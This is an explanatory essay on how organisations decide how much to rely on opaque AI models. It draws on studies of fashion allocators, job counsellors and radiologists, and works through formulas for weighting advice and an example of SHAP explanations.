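# How organisations decide how far to trust AI models they cannot inspect

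## What it means to rely on a model one cannot inspect

Hospitals, banks, retailers, courts and public agencies make many decisions with the help of models, which are computer programs that learn patterns from past records and turn a new case into a score, a forecast, a label or a passage of text. Often the people who act on the output cannot see how the model arrived at it. For example, a radiologist checks a patient's chest CT scan for nodules (small spots that may be early cancers) and finds none. She then opens the result from an AI tool, which has circled a patch of tissue that she took for a blood vessel. The tool gives no reason. She can add a nodule to her report, leave the report as it is or ask for another scan, and she is responsible for whichever she chooses.

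A model is opaque when the people who use it cannot see or follow how it reached an output, though they may still know a good deal about the model. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022), a study of radiologists at an American teaching hospital who regularly disagreed with AI tools, distinguishes being unable to know the reasoning behind one result from being unable to evaluate the tool as a whole. A radiologist may have read that a tool finds cancers about as often as her colleagues do, but that figure describes thousands of scans, and she cannot tell from it whether the tool is right about the one in front of her. The hospital has to decide how far the tool should change its doctors' minds across all of those scans.

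### Where opacity comes from

*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) sets out three sources of opacity that the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, a lack of technical skill among the people looking at the system, and the complexity of the model itself.

Organisations that keep a model secret usually give a reason. A vendor may fear that competitors will copy its credit model, or an agency may fear that applicants will game its rules. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that these worries are sometimes real but would not take them at face value, because secrecy can also hide a biased or careless design. They add that a firm can disclose how often its model errs, in which direction, and for which groups of people without giving its secret away. If a lender's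 model wrongly turns down one group far more often than another, Cofone and Strandburg would have the lender explain the pattern, and a regulator or court could then order it to disclose more.

Lack of skill can also prevent people from inspecting a model. Reading code takes specialist training, so a loan officer who received the complete source code of her bank's scoring program would probably not understand it, even if a programmer at the bank could follow every line.

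Complexity can also prevent a model's own developers from understanding it. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) explains that developers choose a machine-learning system's general architecture, its learning procedure and the data it learns from, but not the values of its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Those numbers interact in ways that make it almost impossible to trace how a given input becomes a given output. An interpretable model, by contrast, is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. The usual example is a small decision tree, which amounts to a chain of if-then questions. *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) notes that "boosting" such a tree, a common machine-learning technique, improves its performance but makes its behaviour far harder to explain. The paper also mentions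 a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. Publishing them all would not make the chatbot any easier to understand. Watching the training does not help much either, because the learning process is itself opaque, as *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues.

Burrell separated these sources because different forms of opacity need different remedies, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adopts her reasoning. A clause in a purchasing contract can end secrecy, and a training course or a new hire can supply skill, but these measures don't make a neural network less complex. In this field, an explanation is an account of why a model gave an output, often produced afterwards by a separate method. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* holds that explanations can help with both missing skill and complexity, but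 that secrecy is harder to remedy and some parties may not want it remedied.

Whether a model is opaque also depends on who is trying to understand it. Zednik starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to a person at a particular time if that person does not then know all the elements relevant to explaining it. One model can therefore be clear to its developers and opaque to everybody else. With a program that estimates the risk of a loan, the teller needs to know what to type into each field and which number to pass to the back office. The engineers need to know which internal variables connect the inputs to the output, and an examiner needs to know whether the program complies with discrimination and data protection law, so an answer that satisfies one of them may be useless to another. The applicant is often in the worst position. Müller (2025),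 in *Deep opacity and AI*, uses the term "shallow opacity" for the case in which a bank tells her only that the system has decided, although the bank could find out why if it wanted to.

Even experts with the skills to understand a model may not fully understand it. Wood and Rebera (2026) observe in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that a model may have too many parts for anyone to examine in full, and that developers may retrain it within weeks or months, before a reviewer has finished with the previous version. Being told that the developers understand a model is therefore weak reassurance for a radiologist who uses it. They may not understand the current version, and even if they do, she does not have their understanding when she reads the model's output.

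### How much weight to give a model

Trust is hard to measure, but its effect on a numerical estimate is easy to measure. Researchers who study how people take advice ask for a first estimate, show the advice, and ask for a final estimate. The weight is how far the person moved, as a share of the distance to the advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

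Suppose a store manager expects to sell 100 coats next month, the model forecasts 140, and she settles on 110. The weight she gave the model is (110 − 100) / (140 − 100), or 0.25. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the model, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted its figure. The weight is undefined when the two estimates are the same. Occasionally it falls below 0 because someone moves away from the advice, or above 1 because someone overshoots it. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* reports that these out-of-range cases made up under 3% of observations and counts them as 0 or 1. The measure also requires a first estimate written down before the manager sees the model's, so a store whose managers open the forecast first cannot tell how much weight they give it.

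Is 0.25 a sensible weight? That depends on how large the errors on each side tend to be. Assume that both estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average, and that their errors are independent. Write H for the standard error of the human, roughly the typical size of her misses, and M for that of the model. If she puts weight w on the model, the variance of the final estimate (its standard error squared) is

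(1 − w)² H² + w² M²

Differentiating with respect to w and setting the result to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

best w = H² / (H² + M²)

The best weight to give the model is the human's error variance divided by the sum of both variances. With a standard error of 20 for the manager and 10 for the model, that weight is 400 / 500, or 0.8, and she should have settled on 132 coats. The combined forecast would then have a standard error of about 8.9 (the square root of 80), compared with about 15.2 at her actual weight of 0.25.

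The assumption of independent errors does a lot of work here. If the manager and the model both rely on last year's sales, and last year was odd, they will miss in the same direction and neither can correct the other. With a correlation r between the errors, the best weight becomes

best w = (H² − rHM) / (H² + M² − 2rHM)

When r = 0.5, this is (400 − 100) / (500 − 200) = 1, so the manager's estimate adds nothing and she does best to copy the model.

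| Weight on the model | Standard error, independent errors | Standard error, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.25 | 15.2 | 16.4 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 13.2 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Averaging the manager's figure with the model's does worse in both columns than adopting the model's figure outright, even though it feels like a fair compromise. If their errors are independent, she improves on the model only when she gives its figure a weight between 0.6 and 1. Even then the improvement is small, and it depends on her having information that the model lacks.

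An organisation can estimate all three quantities (the two error sizes and the correlation) without looking inside the model, provided it records the first estimates and the outcomes. Comparing a model's outputs with outcomes is called outcomes analysis. It is part of validation, which tests whether a model performs as expected for its intended use, both before and during that use. Without such records, opacity is most harmful when judging the correlation, because a manager who cannot see what the forecast is based on cannot tell whether it relies on the same information as her own judgement.

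People tend to give advice less weight than this arithmetic would recommend for a good model. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good quality. In the coat example, with independent errors, a weight of 0.48 would leave the manager with a standard error of about 11.5, worse than the model alone. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people gave AI advice more weight, 0.65 for a company's system and 0.55 for a personal one, though with wide margins of error. An alternative calculation put the personal system at 0.41, so small differences between such figures mean little.

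People may discount advice partly because they can see their own reasons but not the advisor's, one of several mechanisms that *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists. If so, an opaque model starts at a disadvantage however accurate it is. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that is more awkward for organisations: the weight people give an algorithm's prediction depends only weakly on how informative it is compared with their own, although under the formula for weighting advice it should depend strongly on this.

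### Following the right outputs

The average weight people give a model's advice does not show whether they follow it in the right cases. Suppose two loan officers each adopt the model's figure in eight cases out of ten and keep their own in the other two. One keeps her own figure where the model is wrong, and the other where he happens to feel strongly. Their results differ even though their average weights are the same. The first officer's reliance is calibrated, which means she follows the model where it is likely to be right and departs from it where it is likely to be wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that both conditions must hold. When the output is a label, such as whether a nodule is present, there is no distance to measure. Researchers can instead count how often people switch to the model's answer, but that count also does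 not show whether they switched in the right cases.

An override is a human decision that departs from the model's recommendation. People can rely on a model too much or too little. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output when the available evidence should have led one to reject it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military and traced the problem to how people ration their attention. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a model's advice even though the model performs better than the alternative. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) cites Dietvorst and colleagues for the finding that people under-rely on algorithms after seeing them err, and Logg and colleagues on over-reliance.

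The terms "algorithm aversion" and "automation bias" are easy to misuse. A radiologist who leaves an area the tool circled out of her report shows algorithm aversion only if the tool does better than she does on scans of that kind. If she accepts a false circle, that is automation bias only if something on the scan could have warned her. A single case seldom shows whether either term applies, so a manager who sees many overrides can only guess that the staff are stubborn.

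### Routines and authority

Staff follow routines, which are repeated and shared ways of doing a task, rather than deciding in each case how much weight to give a model's output. A routine may be written in a manual or may have formed through use. For a radiologist using an AI tool, "read the scan first, then open the tool's result" and "if the tool finds nothing, move on" are both routines, though probably only the first is in the manual. Together, they can determine how much the tool matters before the radiologist has looked at anything.

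The manual also says who decides, and it may be wrong about that. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In their model a superior can always overrule her subordinate. If she has not informed herself, however, she does best to approve what he proposes, because anything she picked on her own might be worse. Her expected payoff, with the symbols slightly simplified, is

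E·B + (1 − E)·e·a·B − the cost of informing herself

If a superior's best option is worth B to her, she informs herself about the options with probability E. Her subordinate is informed with probability e, and she can expect a share a of B from the option he prefers. Her gain per unit increase in E is B(1 − e·a), less the extra effort. Before subtracting effort, the gain is 0.75B if e and a are both 0.5, and 0.19B if both are 0.9. She therefore has less reason to check a subordinate who is more competent and like-minded, and she will check him even less if she has too many matters to handle. He then has real authority over the decision, although she keeps formal authority.

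Aghion and Tirole were writing about people, and their theory needs some adjustment when the subordinate is a model. A model has no career to advance, so the divergence of interests that the parameter a measures must have another source, such as a gap between what the developers trained the model to predict and what the organisation wants. The argument that delegation encourages a subordinate to show initiative also has no obvious counterpart. But the reasoning about the superior still applies well enough. For example, a radiologist with a long queue and a tool that is usually right has a strong incentive to sign what it marks.

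Economists use "agent" for the subordinate, but in writing on AI it means a system that carries out a series of actions with tools, rather than giving one output for a person to act on. An agent that looks up a customer's record, drafts a reply and issues a refund gives no single figure for a person to move towards, so the weight formula does not apply to it directly, though the question of who has real authority still does.

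### Five views

Opinions differ on how an organisation should decide how far to trust a model it cannot inspect. One view is that people should not act on an output unless they have an explanation of it or, better, an interpretable model. Another is that professionals should check each output against their own evidence and override it when it does not hold up. A third is that organisations should judge the model by its measured results, using validation, outcomes analysis and effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed. A fourth is that organisations should limit what the model may do, as in envelopment, which means controlling a model's inputs, training data, outputs and permitted tasks so that an organisation can use it safely without understanding it. A fifth is that staff should follow the model by default, because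 their overrides may well do more harm than good. In practice organisations combine these approaches. The organisation that Asatiani and colleagues studied, for example, set boundaries for its models, curated their training data and weighed explainability when choosing among them.

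## The view that users need an explanation

The case for requiring explanations is that someone who receives only a score can't check what it is based on. Suppose a loan officer's screen shows that an applicant has a 30% risk of default, and the bank's limit is 20%. If the officer can see that the model counted a debt the applicant repaid last month, he can correct the mistake. Otherwise, he wouldn't know the model had counted the debt, and could only accept the figure or distrust it on general grounds. Radiologists who receive an unexplained result from an AI tool are in much the same position.

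The officer also has to tell the applicant something, and "the system declined you" gives her nothing to correct or contest. If he can tell her that an old debt pushed up her score, she can correct or contest that. The officer can also learn about the model from its reasons. If the scores that look wrong to him are often based on irregular income, he can take more care with freelancers long before the bank has enough repayment records to show that the model does badly on them.

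The best argument for explanations may be that they can reveal errors the model shares with its user. If a store manager learns that the model's forecast rests on the same sales figures as her own, she knows that their agreement is only weak evidence that either forecast is right.

All of these arguments depend on people being able to tell a bad reason from one that merely surprises them. If they can't, seeing reasons may lead them to reject good outputs, or to accept bad ones more readily.

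### A model one can follow, and an explanation added afterwards

An interpretable model and an explanation added to an opaque one, the two routes to transparency that *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) sets out, put different things on the user's screen. Take an invented example of an allocator, the employee who decides how many handbags to send to a shop next week:

| | Interpretable model | Opaque model with an explanation |
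|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 9 bags | 15 bags |
| Reasons on the screen | 0.5 × 12 sold last week + 0.3 × 8 the week before + 0.2 × 5 the week before that = 9.4 | Ordinary week 9, holiday +4, promotion +2 |

The reasons in the middle column contain the model's complete calculation. If the allocator finds out that one customer bought 6 of last week's 12 bags, she can replace the 12 with a 6 and get 6.4, the same result the model would have given.

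The numbers in the right-hand column come from a second calculation, though they look just as clear. SHAP, a common method of this kind, treats the features of a case as players in a cooperative game and divides the output among them. Suppose the opaque model would send 9 bags in an ordinary week, 12 in a holiday week, 10 in a week with a promotion and 15 in a week with both. The holiday adds 3 bags if it is counted first (from 9 to 12) and 5 if it is counted second (from 10 to 15), so SHAP credits it with the average, 4. The promotion adds 1 or 3, so its credit is 2. The two credits sum to 6 bags, the difference between 15 and 9.

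Now suppose head office cancels the promotion. The allocator, going by her screen, would take off 2 bags and send 13, but the model would send 12. Promotions have a larger effect on this model's output in holiday weeks, which the averaging has hidden. The explanation applies the method correctly but still misleads her about what the model would do.

That is a reason to prefer interpretable models if they are accurate enough, which is disputed. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, three philosophers writing about medicine, say that initial demand for explainable AI was followed by warnings from several authors that more interpretable systems would probably be less accurate. The answer probably depends on the task, and an organisation can find out by building both kinds of model and testing them on the same past cases.

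Researchers sometimes use "explanation" for something that contains less information than either column of the table. In a lemonade-stand game in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), some players saw only a recommendation to make 6 cups. Others also read that the recommendation drew on several years of data from lemonade stands, and another group read that it used their own previous sales and market demand as well. Players can't use any of this to check the recommendation, although it may well make the advice sound better. When studies of "explanations" seem to contradict one another, the explanations they tested are sometimes quite different things.

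### Stock decisions at a fashion company

The best-known field test of an interpretable model produced a result unfavourable to it. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of a large multinational fashion company where allocators decided how many products to send to each store. Brown's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman.

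The interpretable model was a weighted moving average of the previous three weeks' sales, similar to the one in the handbag example. The other was a machine-learning model that used sixteen weeks of sales and information such as promotions and holidays. Allocators received recommendations from the moving average for half of their decisions and from the machine-learning model for the other half. Both models produced recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgements, so the allocators had occasion to reject advice from each.

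Where allocators felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted the uninterpretable model's recommendations more often and performed better with it, although the two models performed at a similar level. Brown reports that where the models were about equally good, overruling the interpretable one, a moving average, led to more frequent stockouts, fewer sales and lower revenue. On the whole, then, rejecting it did not reflect better knowledge of the stores.

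To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten decision makers, two managers and two of the algorithms' developers. They concluded that there were two reasons. One was that when the moving average produced a surprising number, allocators looked into it, came up with a story about how the inputs had led to it, and overruled the model because of that story. The researchers call this overconfident troubleshooting, because the allocators believed they understood complex processes better than they did. Allocators could not do the same with the machine-learning model, because they could not see how its inputs led to its output.

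The other factor was that the allocators knew respected peers had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model. People who are unsure what to do often look at what others with similar experience have done, and DeStefano and colleagues argue that the allocators treated their peers' involvement as a reason to accept recommendations they could not assess for themselves. In their account, the higher acceptance required both the peers' involvement and the model's opacity.

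The models differed in their data and complexity as well as in how easily staff could follow them, and the allocators associated one of them with colleagues they respected. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much of the difference came from hiding the reasoning. If the company had brought in the same colleagues to test the moving average, the allocators might have argued with it less. Involving peers would presumably also raise acceptance of a poor model, unless their testing caught its faults.

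Nor did the experiment test explanations of the added kind, because the machine-learning model came without any.

### Job counsellors and the college degree

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at a public employment service in the European Union. The researchers built a model that predicted whether a newly registered jobseeker would stay involuntarily out of work for a year or more. Counsellors saw a risk score and an assessment of low, medium or high, which they could keep or replace with their own. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

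The experiment ran in six job centres from October 2019 to June 2020. In three of them, 79 counsellors also saw six features that SHAP picked out. For a jobseeker the model rated high risk, these were the six that most raised the predicted risk. The 77 counsellors in the other three centres saw no explanation. In December 2021, Wan and colleagues collected data on which jobseekers had stayed unemployed.

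The researchers suspected that explanations would cause trouble when they displayed a feature the counsellors disagreed with, so they first looked for one. Using data from the centres without explanations, they fitted one simple statistical model to the algorithm's predictions and another to the counsellors' changes. They found a disagreement over college education. The algorithm tended to give people with a degree a higher risk, while the counsellors tended to lower those people's risk assessments.

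Wan and colleagues then looked at 5,728 cases that the model had rated as high risk, and estimated an equation that, with its controls for the risk score and the date left out, comes to

accuracy = a + b × (explanation shown) + c × (degree among the top factors) + d × (both)

For the centres without explanations, "degree among the top factors" means that a degree would have been on the list if there had been one. The estimate of b was −0.035, so final assessments were 3.5 percentage points less accurate with explanations on the screen when the list did not include a degree. The estimate of d was −0.104, so a list that did include a degree added 10.4 points to that loss, for a total of about 14 points.

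Most of the loss of accuracy came from cases where counsellors changed the model's assessment. Among jobseekers whose degree was on the list, or would have been if their centre had shown explanations, changed assessments were about 16 points less accurate than unchanged ones in the centres without explanations and about 28 points less accurate in the centres with them (sums of the paper's coefficients). Counsellors chose which assessments to change, so neither gap cleanly measures the effect of changing them. Still, the pattern fits Wan and colleagues' account, in which the explanation draws counsellors' attention to the one feature they disagree with and away from everything else about the jobseeker. Counsellors who kept the assessment felt surer of it when the degree was on the list, but those who changed it did not.

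With only three centres on each side, the 3.5-point loss could easily reflect some difference between the centres. The larger effect is less open to this objection because it compares cases within the same centres. The pandemic also arrived in the middle of the experiment, and a counsellor's belief that a degree protects people from long unemployment might have led to better decisions in another year. Wan and colleagues accept that prior beliefs can contain useful information that an algorithm lacks. In that case the same conflict could improve decisions, and they say an organisation can't determine in advance whether it will help or harm them.

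The counsellors at the job centres and the allocators at Tapestry made a similar mistake. Both groups saw a reason they found implausible and trusted their own account instead, which in both places was worse than the model's. A loan officer who notices a debt that the applicant has already repaid is in a different position, because he can look up the repayment. A counsellor can't look up whether a degree raises this person's risk, so she can only compare the explanation with what she already believes. The case for explanations is much stronger where people can check the reasons against a fact than where they can only agree or disagree with them.

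### Do explanations help people reject wrong outputs?

Experimental results are mixed on whether explanations make people's reliance on AI better calibrated. The most encouraging result comes from Senoner and colleagues (2024). *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* cites them as finding that transparent algorithms improved experts' performance, with experts following accurate recommendations more often and finding it easier to reject inaccurate ones.

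*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 study by Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, which found that too much information about a model leads people to follow both its correct and its incorrect outputs more often. It also describes an experiment by Ahn and colleagues in which making a model interpretable did not robustly increase trust. Information about the model's accuracy did, but neither improved people's performance much. Research on older recommendation systems found that explanations could strengthen users' trust, but *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* points out that this literature mostly explains how trust forms and doesn't help anyone evaluate whether a particular recommendation deserves it. A vendor could therefore truthfully report that customers trust its product more with explanations switched on, but this wouldn't tell a hospital whether its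 doctors catch more errors.

One difficulty is that people often fail to take in what they are told. In a hiring experiment in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), 376 of the 961 participants who received recommendations (39%) wrongly answered a comprehension question about their own algorithm. The study's results support the view that understanding the algorithm is vital if people and algorithm together are to do better than either alone. In an experiment on risk assessments by Green and a co-author, participants in every condition were unable to evaluate the accuracy of the tool's predictions or their own, and they did not adjust their reliance to the tool's performance.

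### Telling people where the model is weak

If people can't work out from a model's reasons when it is likely to be wrong, an organisation could tell them directly. Behzad and colleagues tested this with 272 American adults, who read a table of facts about a person, such as age, education and hours worked, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000. They did 10 practice cases and then 40 that counted towards a bonus, and after each one they learned whether they had been right. A control group worked alone. The other four groups saw the predictions of a model that was right in 32 of the 40 cases, and three of them also received some information about its reliability.

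One group read at the start that the model was right 80% of the time. Another saw the model's confidence in each prediction. For the last group, Behzad and colleagues trained a decision tree on the model's mistakes. The tree sorted people into clusters, and this group saw how often the model was right about people in the same cluster as the person being assessed, for example 82.5%.

| What participants saw | Average score | Correct out of 40 |
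|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.780 | 31.2 |
| Prediction only | 0.790 | 31.6 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy of 80% | 0.796 | 31.8 |
| Prediction and confidence in this case | 0.825 | 33.0 |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 0.815 | 32.6 |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. They were also the only groups to beat the model, by at most one case in 40. Someone who copied every prediction would have scored 0.800, slightly above the average in the groups that saw only the prediction, or only the prediction and the overall accuracy.

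By design, the reliability figure was suitably low for half of the model's eight errors and misleadingly high for the other half. Compared with participants who saw only the prediction, those who also saw the figure were less likely to follow a wrong prediction when the figure was low and more likely to when it was high. The tree that produced the cluster figures was only 66% accurate at telling the model's correct predictions from its mistakes. An organisation that wants to give its staff such figures should first find out how often they are low when the model is wrong. It might also start with the simpler version, because the differences between the confidence and cluster groups were not statistically significant.

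Information about results may have a similar use. At the fashion retailer Zara, managers set sale prices with the help of a recommendation tool. They were given feedback on the revenue they had achieved, in a form that was easier to interpret but did not explain how the tool worked. IESE Business School reports that the managers who had overridden the tool most then followed it more often.

### How far the results travel

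Participants in the income experiment learned the right answer within seconds, whereas the job counsellors received no feedback on their accuracy. An allocator finds out how the bags sold, but not how they would have sold if she had followed the other number. These differences probably matter a good deal, since a person who never learns the outcome cannot discover that her objections to the model are usually mistaken. Wan and colleagues propose showing counsellors where they and the algorithm have each gone wrong, and explaining why the model associates a degree with higher risk. They did not test either idea, and a counsellor given both kinds of information might have used the list of features quite differently.

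Another difference from ordinary work is that the income experiment took most people about fifteen minutes, which is too short for anyone to form habits. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) addresses how to measure the effects of repeated exposure to an algorithm. People in ordinary jobs may also be able to choose whether to use a tool, unlike participants in an experiment. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) points out that people have to decide to consult a tool regularly before they can rely on it. If explanations persuade a sceptical doctor to open a good tool that she would otherwise ignore, they may be worth having even if they don't improve her judgement in individual cases. An experiment that shows everyone the model's output can't detect this benefit.

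The models in these experiments also produced numbers or categories from a table of facts, so the results provide little evidence about AI systems that justify their own answers in fluent prose. Such a justification may persuade a reader whether or not it describes how the system reached its answer.

### Explanations for other people

Defenders of explanations can accept all of this evidence and still require explanations, because people other than users also need reasons. In their study, Wan and colleagues needed a simplified account of their model to find out what it had learned. This account showed that the model gave a higher risk to people over 56 and, with the largest coefficient of all, to people who received a social integration subsidy. A lawyer or auditor at an employment service would want to know both before any counsellor used the model. The decision tree in the income experiment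 had 517 nodes, and the researchers did not show it to participants for fear of overwhelming them, but a developer could take the time to study it and learn where the model needs better data.

The people a decision affects need something different. A rejected loan applicant wants to know whether the bank's facts are right and what she would have to change to get the loan. As the handbag example shows, SHAP credits do not reliably tell her what to change. A "what-if" explanation addresses that question directly by showing how the output would change if one of the facts were different. The risk of distracting the loan officer matters much less here, since the bank can send the explanation to the applicant without putting it on the officer's screen.

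Evidence from inside firms fits this reply only in part. The Danish agency that Asatiani and colleagues studied considered explainability when it chose its models, which is a use by developers and managers, though it also used some inscrutable models. In *Explainable AI based Interventions for Pre-season Decision Making in Fashion Retail* (2020), however, the intended users were business staff. Three designers and three buyers at a fashion firm rated a forecasting system on 100 randomly chosen products. They trusted its SHAP explanations of why a product would sell more than its what-if charts. They also generally found it useful to see similar-looking products from past seasons, which a buyer can check against the sales records. Six people's ratings are weak evidence, and they measure what the staff liked, not whether they bought better stock.

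## The view that professionals should examine each output

People who think professionals should examine each output believe that an expert can test a result without knowing how the model reached it, provided she has other evidence about the case. For example, a fashion buyer can check a forecast against last year's sales of similar products, even if the forecast comes with no explanation.

This view fits radiology well. When an AI tool circles a patch of lung that a radiologist took for a blood vessel, she can scroll through the neighbouring images of the CT scan. A vessel continues from one image to the next, whereas a nodule stops abruptly. She may also have evidence that the tool lacks, such as the patient's medical history. She is also responsible for the report, and one radiologist whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed asked how anyone could trust the machine so much when, "at the end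 of the day, you're still responsible."

How much she learns from checking depends on how differently the evidence would look if the tool were right and if it were wrong:

odds after checking = odds before checking × (chance of seeing this if the tool is right / chance of seeing this if the tool is wrong)

Suppose that 30% of the circles she did not expect turn out to be nodules, which makes the odds 3 to 7, and that the patch stops abruptly in 90% of nodules and 10% of vessels. She can check whether it stops with a few seconds of scrolling. If it does, she multiplies the odds by 9 and gets 27 to 7, or a probability of about 79%. If it continues, the probability falls to about 5%. But if what she sees is equally likely for a nodule and a vessel, she multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability stays at 30% however long she looks.

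### Three departments in one hospital

Over ten months, starting in January 2019, Lebovitz and colleagues spent more than 500 hours watching radiologists work at a teaching hospital they call Urbanside. They documented over 1,000 cases and held 33 interviews. The 40 radiologists worked in three departments, one using an AI tool to look for lung cancer, one to look for breast cancer and one to estimate the age of children's bones. Published studies rated all three tools about as good as radiologists, but none showed how it reached its results. In each department the radiologists formed their own opinion before considering the tool's result, and in most cases the two differed.

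A lung radiologist first examined the scan on her own. She scrolled quickly through images that each showed a five-millimetre slice of the chest, then more slowly through one-millimetre slices, following each white spot to see whether it was a vessel. She measured any nodules and compared them with earlier scans. One radiologist found a three-millimetre nodule that had been the same size five years before, and felt sure it was harmless.

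She opened the tool's result only after this, and the display jumped to the first circle. The circle often marked a place where she had found nothing. She zoomed in and scrolled through the surrounding tissue. She adjusted the contrast to judge the area's size, shape and density, and checked earlier scans to see whether any of these had changed. Then she accepted or rejected the result. One radiologist who faced three unexpected circles rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Another rejected two circles because he recognised them as bits of bone that can look like nodules, and he was more confident in his report afterwards.

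Lebovitz and colleagues call these steps "AI interrogation practices". The radiologist mostly repeated the steps of her first reading at a place she had passed over. It hardly mattered that she couldn't see the tool's reasoning, because once it had shown her where to look, she could gather the evidence herself. The method helps less when the tool leaves a nodule unmarked. She can look at the nodule again, but she can't tell whether the tool classified it as harmless or failed to detect it.

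The lung radiologists valued the tool. When it failed to load one afternoon, one of them messaged the technician, then phoned, and worked on another case while she waited. After learning of the technical fault, she went through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote her report without the tool.

Breast radiologists had a similar tool, which placed small shapes on the mammogram wherever it had classified tissue as malignant. They usually glanced at the marked area and dismissed the result. One said that she "blew off" many of the results, because the tool picked up ordinary scars and harmless calcium deposits. Another had seen the marked mass on the patient's images from a couple of years earlier and already knew it didn't matter. Some of these dismissals were probably sensible, because a radiologist who has just examined an area and compared it with old images learns little from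 a mark that shows only a location.

The radiologists gave no more weight to a missing mark. One explained that if an area worried her, she could not decide against a biopsy on the grounds that the tool had left it unmarked. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back for more images because of an area the tool had not marked, and a colleague who read the new images judged it benign. Lebovitz and colleagues note that radiologists often judged an area benign after such extra tests. Giving missing marks more weight might have spared some women a second visit, but it might also have led the department to miss cancers.

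To estimate bone age, radiologists compared a single x-ray of a child's hand with a textbook of standard images, one for each year of age. The tool gave its answer in years and months, which puzzled them because their own method gave less detailed ages. When the tool's estimate differed from theirs, they looked again at the same x-ray and book. One radiologist put a boy between 8 and 9, and the tool put him close to 10. She tried to work out why, found nothing new and kept her own estimate. In the odds formula, her second look had a ratio close to 1, since she would probably have seen the same thing whether she or the tool was right.

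Before the hospital adopted the bone-age tool, studies had found that it matched radiologists' verdicts of "normal" or "abnormal" in over 95% of test cases. The tool and the radiologists could still have disagreed often about age, because two estimates can differ by a year and both lead to a verdict of "normal". A department with such a tool could ask its staff to examine only the disagreements that would change the verdict.

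### Why only one department questioned the results

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three things affected whether radiologists questioned the tool's results: whether the tool could reduce their uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other evidence was available. The lung radiologists worried most about overlooking a nodule, and a tool that marks locations helps with that. The breast radiologists found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was malignant, which an unexplained mark does little to resolve. A CT scan also gives radiologists many more ways to look again than a hand x-ray does.

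These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them. It covered only three departments, which differed in several respects at once, so it cannot show which difference mattered most. Attitudes to AI and seniority are less likely explanations, because attitudes were much the same across the departments, and senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways. Owning a tool also does not show that a department found it useful. Many American breast screening centres bought AI after the government required insurers in 2003 to pay for its use.

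Lebovitz and colleagues describe the breast and bone-age departments as "unengaged" and argue that this kind of human check is close to automation. That seems right for people who accept results without thought. But the radiologists in these two departments mostly ignored the results, so their diagnoses were roughly what they would have been without a tool, and opening it took extra time.

A serious objection to examining every output is the time it takes. Each breast radiologist assessed over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each, on average. At three minutes each, 100 patients take five hours. If the tool's result differed from the radiologist's for 70 of them and each difference took two minutes to look into, this would add 2 hours and 20 minutes to the day. The tool provides a second opinion on every patient, whereas radiologists ask colleagues for one only when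 they are in particular doubt.

Professionals can also choose a colleague whose record they know. *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (Lebovitz, 2019), an earlier paper on the same hospital, describes a breast radiologist who took a tricky case to a colleague because that colleague called back only 6% of her patients, far better than the department average. It also reports that AI tools made routine diagnoses less routine, and that radiologists weighed the extra time against a possible gain in accuracy. A hospital that buys a tool to save time may therefore discourage the questioning that makes the tool useful.

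We don't know whether the lung radiologists' extra work led to better diagnoses. Lebovitz and colleagues had no full record of what later happened to the patients, and the labels that developers use to test such tools often lack strong outside confirmation. The lung department gave its tool more weight than the other departments gave theirs, but neither this nor its radiologists' greater confidence shows that its reliance was better calibrated.

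### Doctors facing advice that is sometimes wrong

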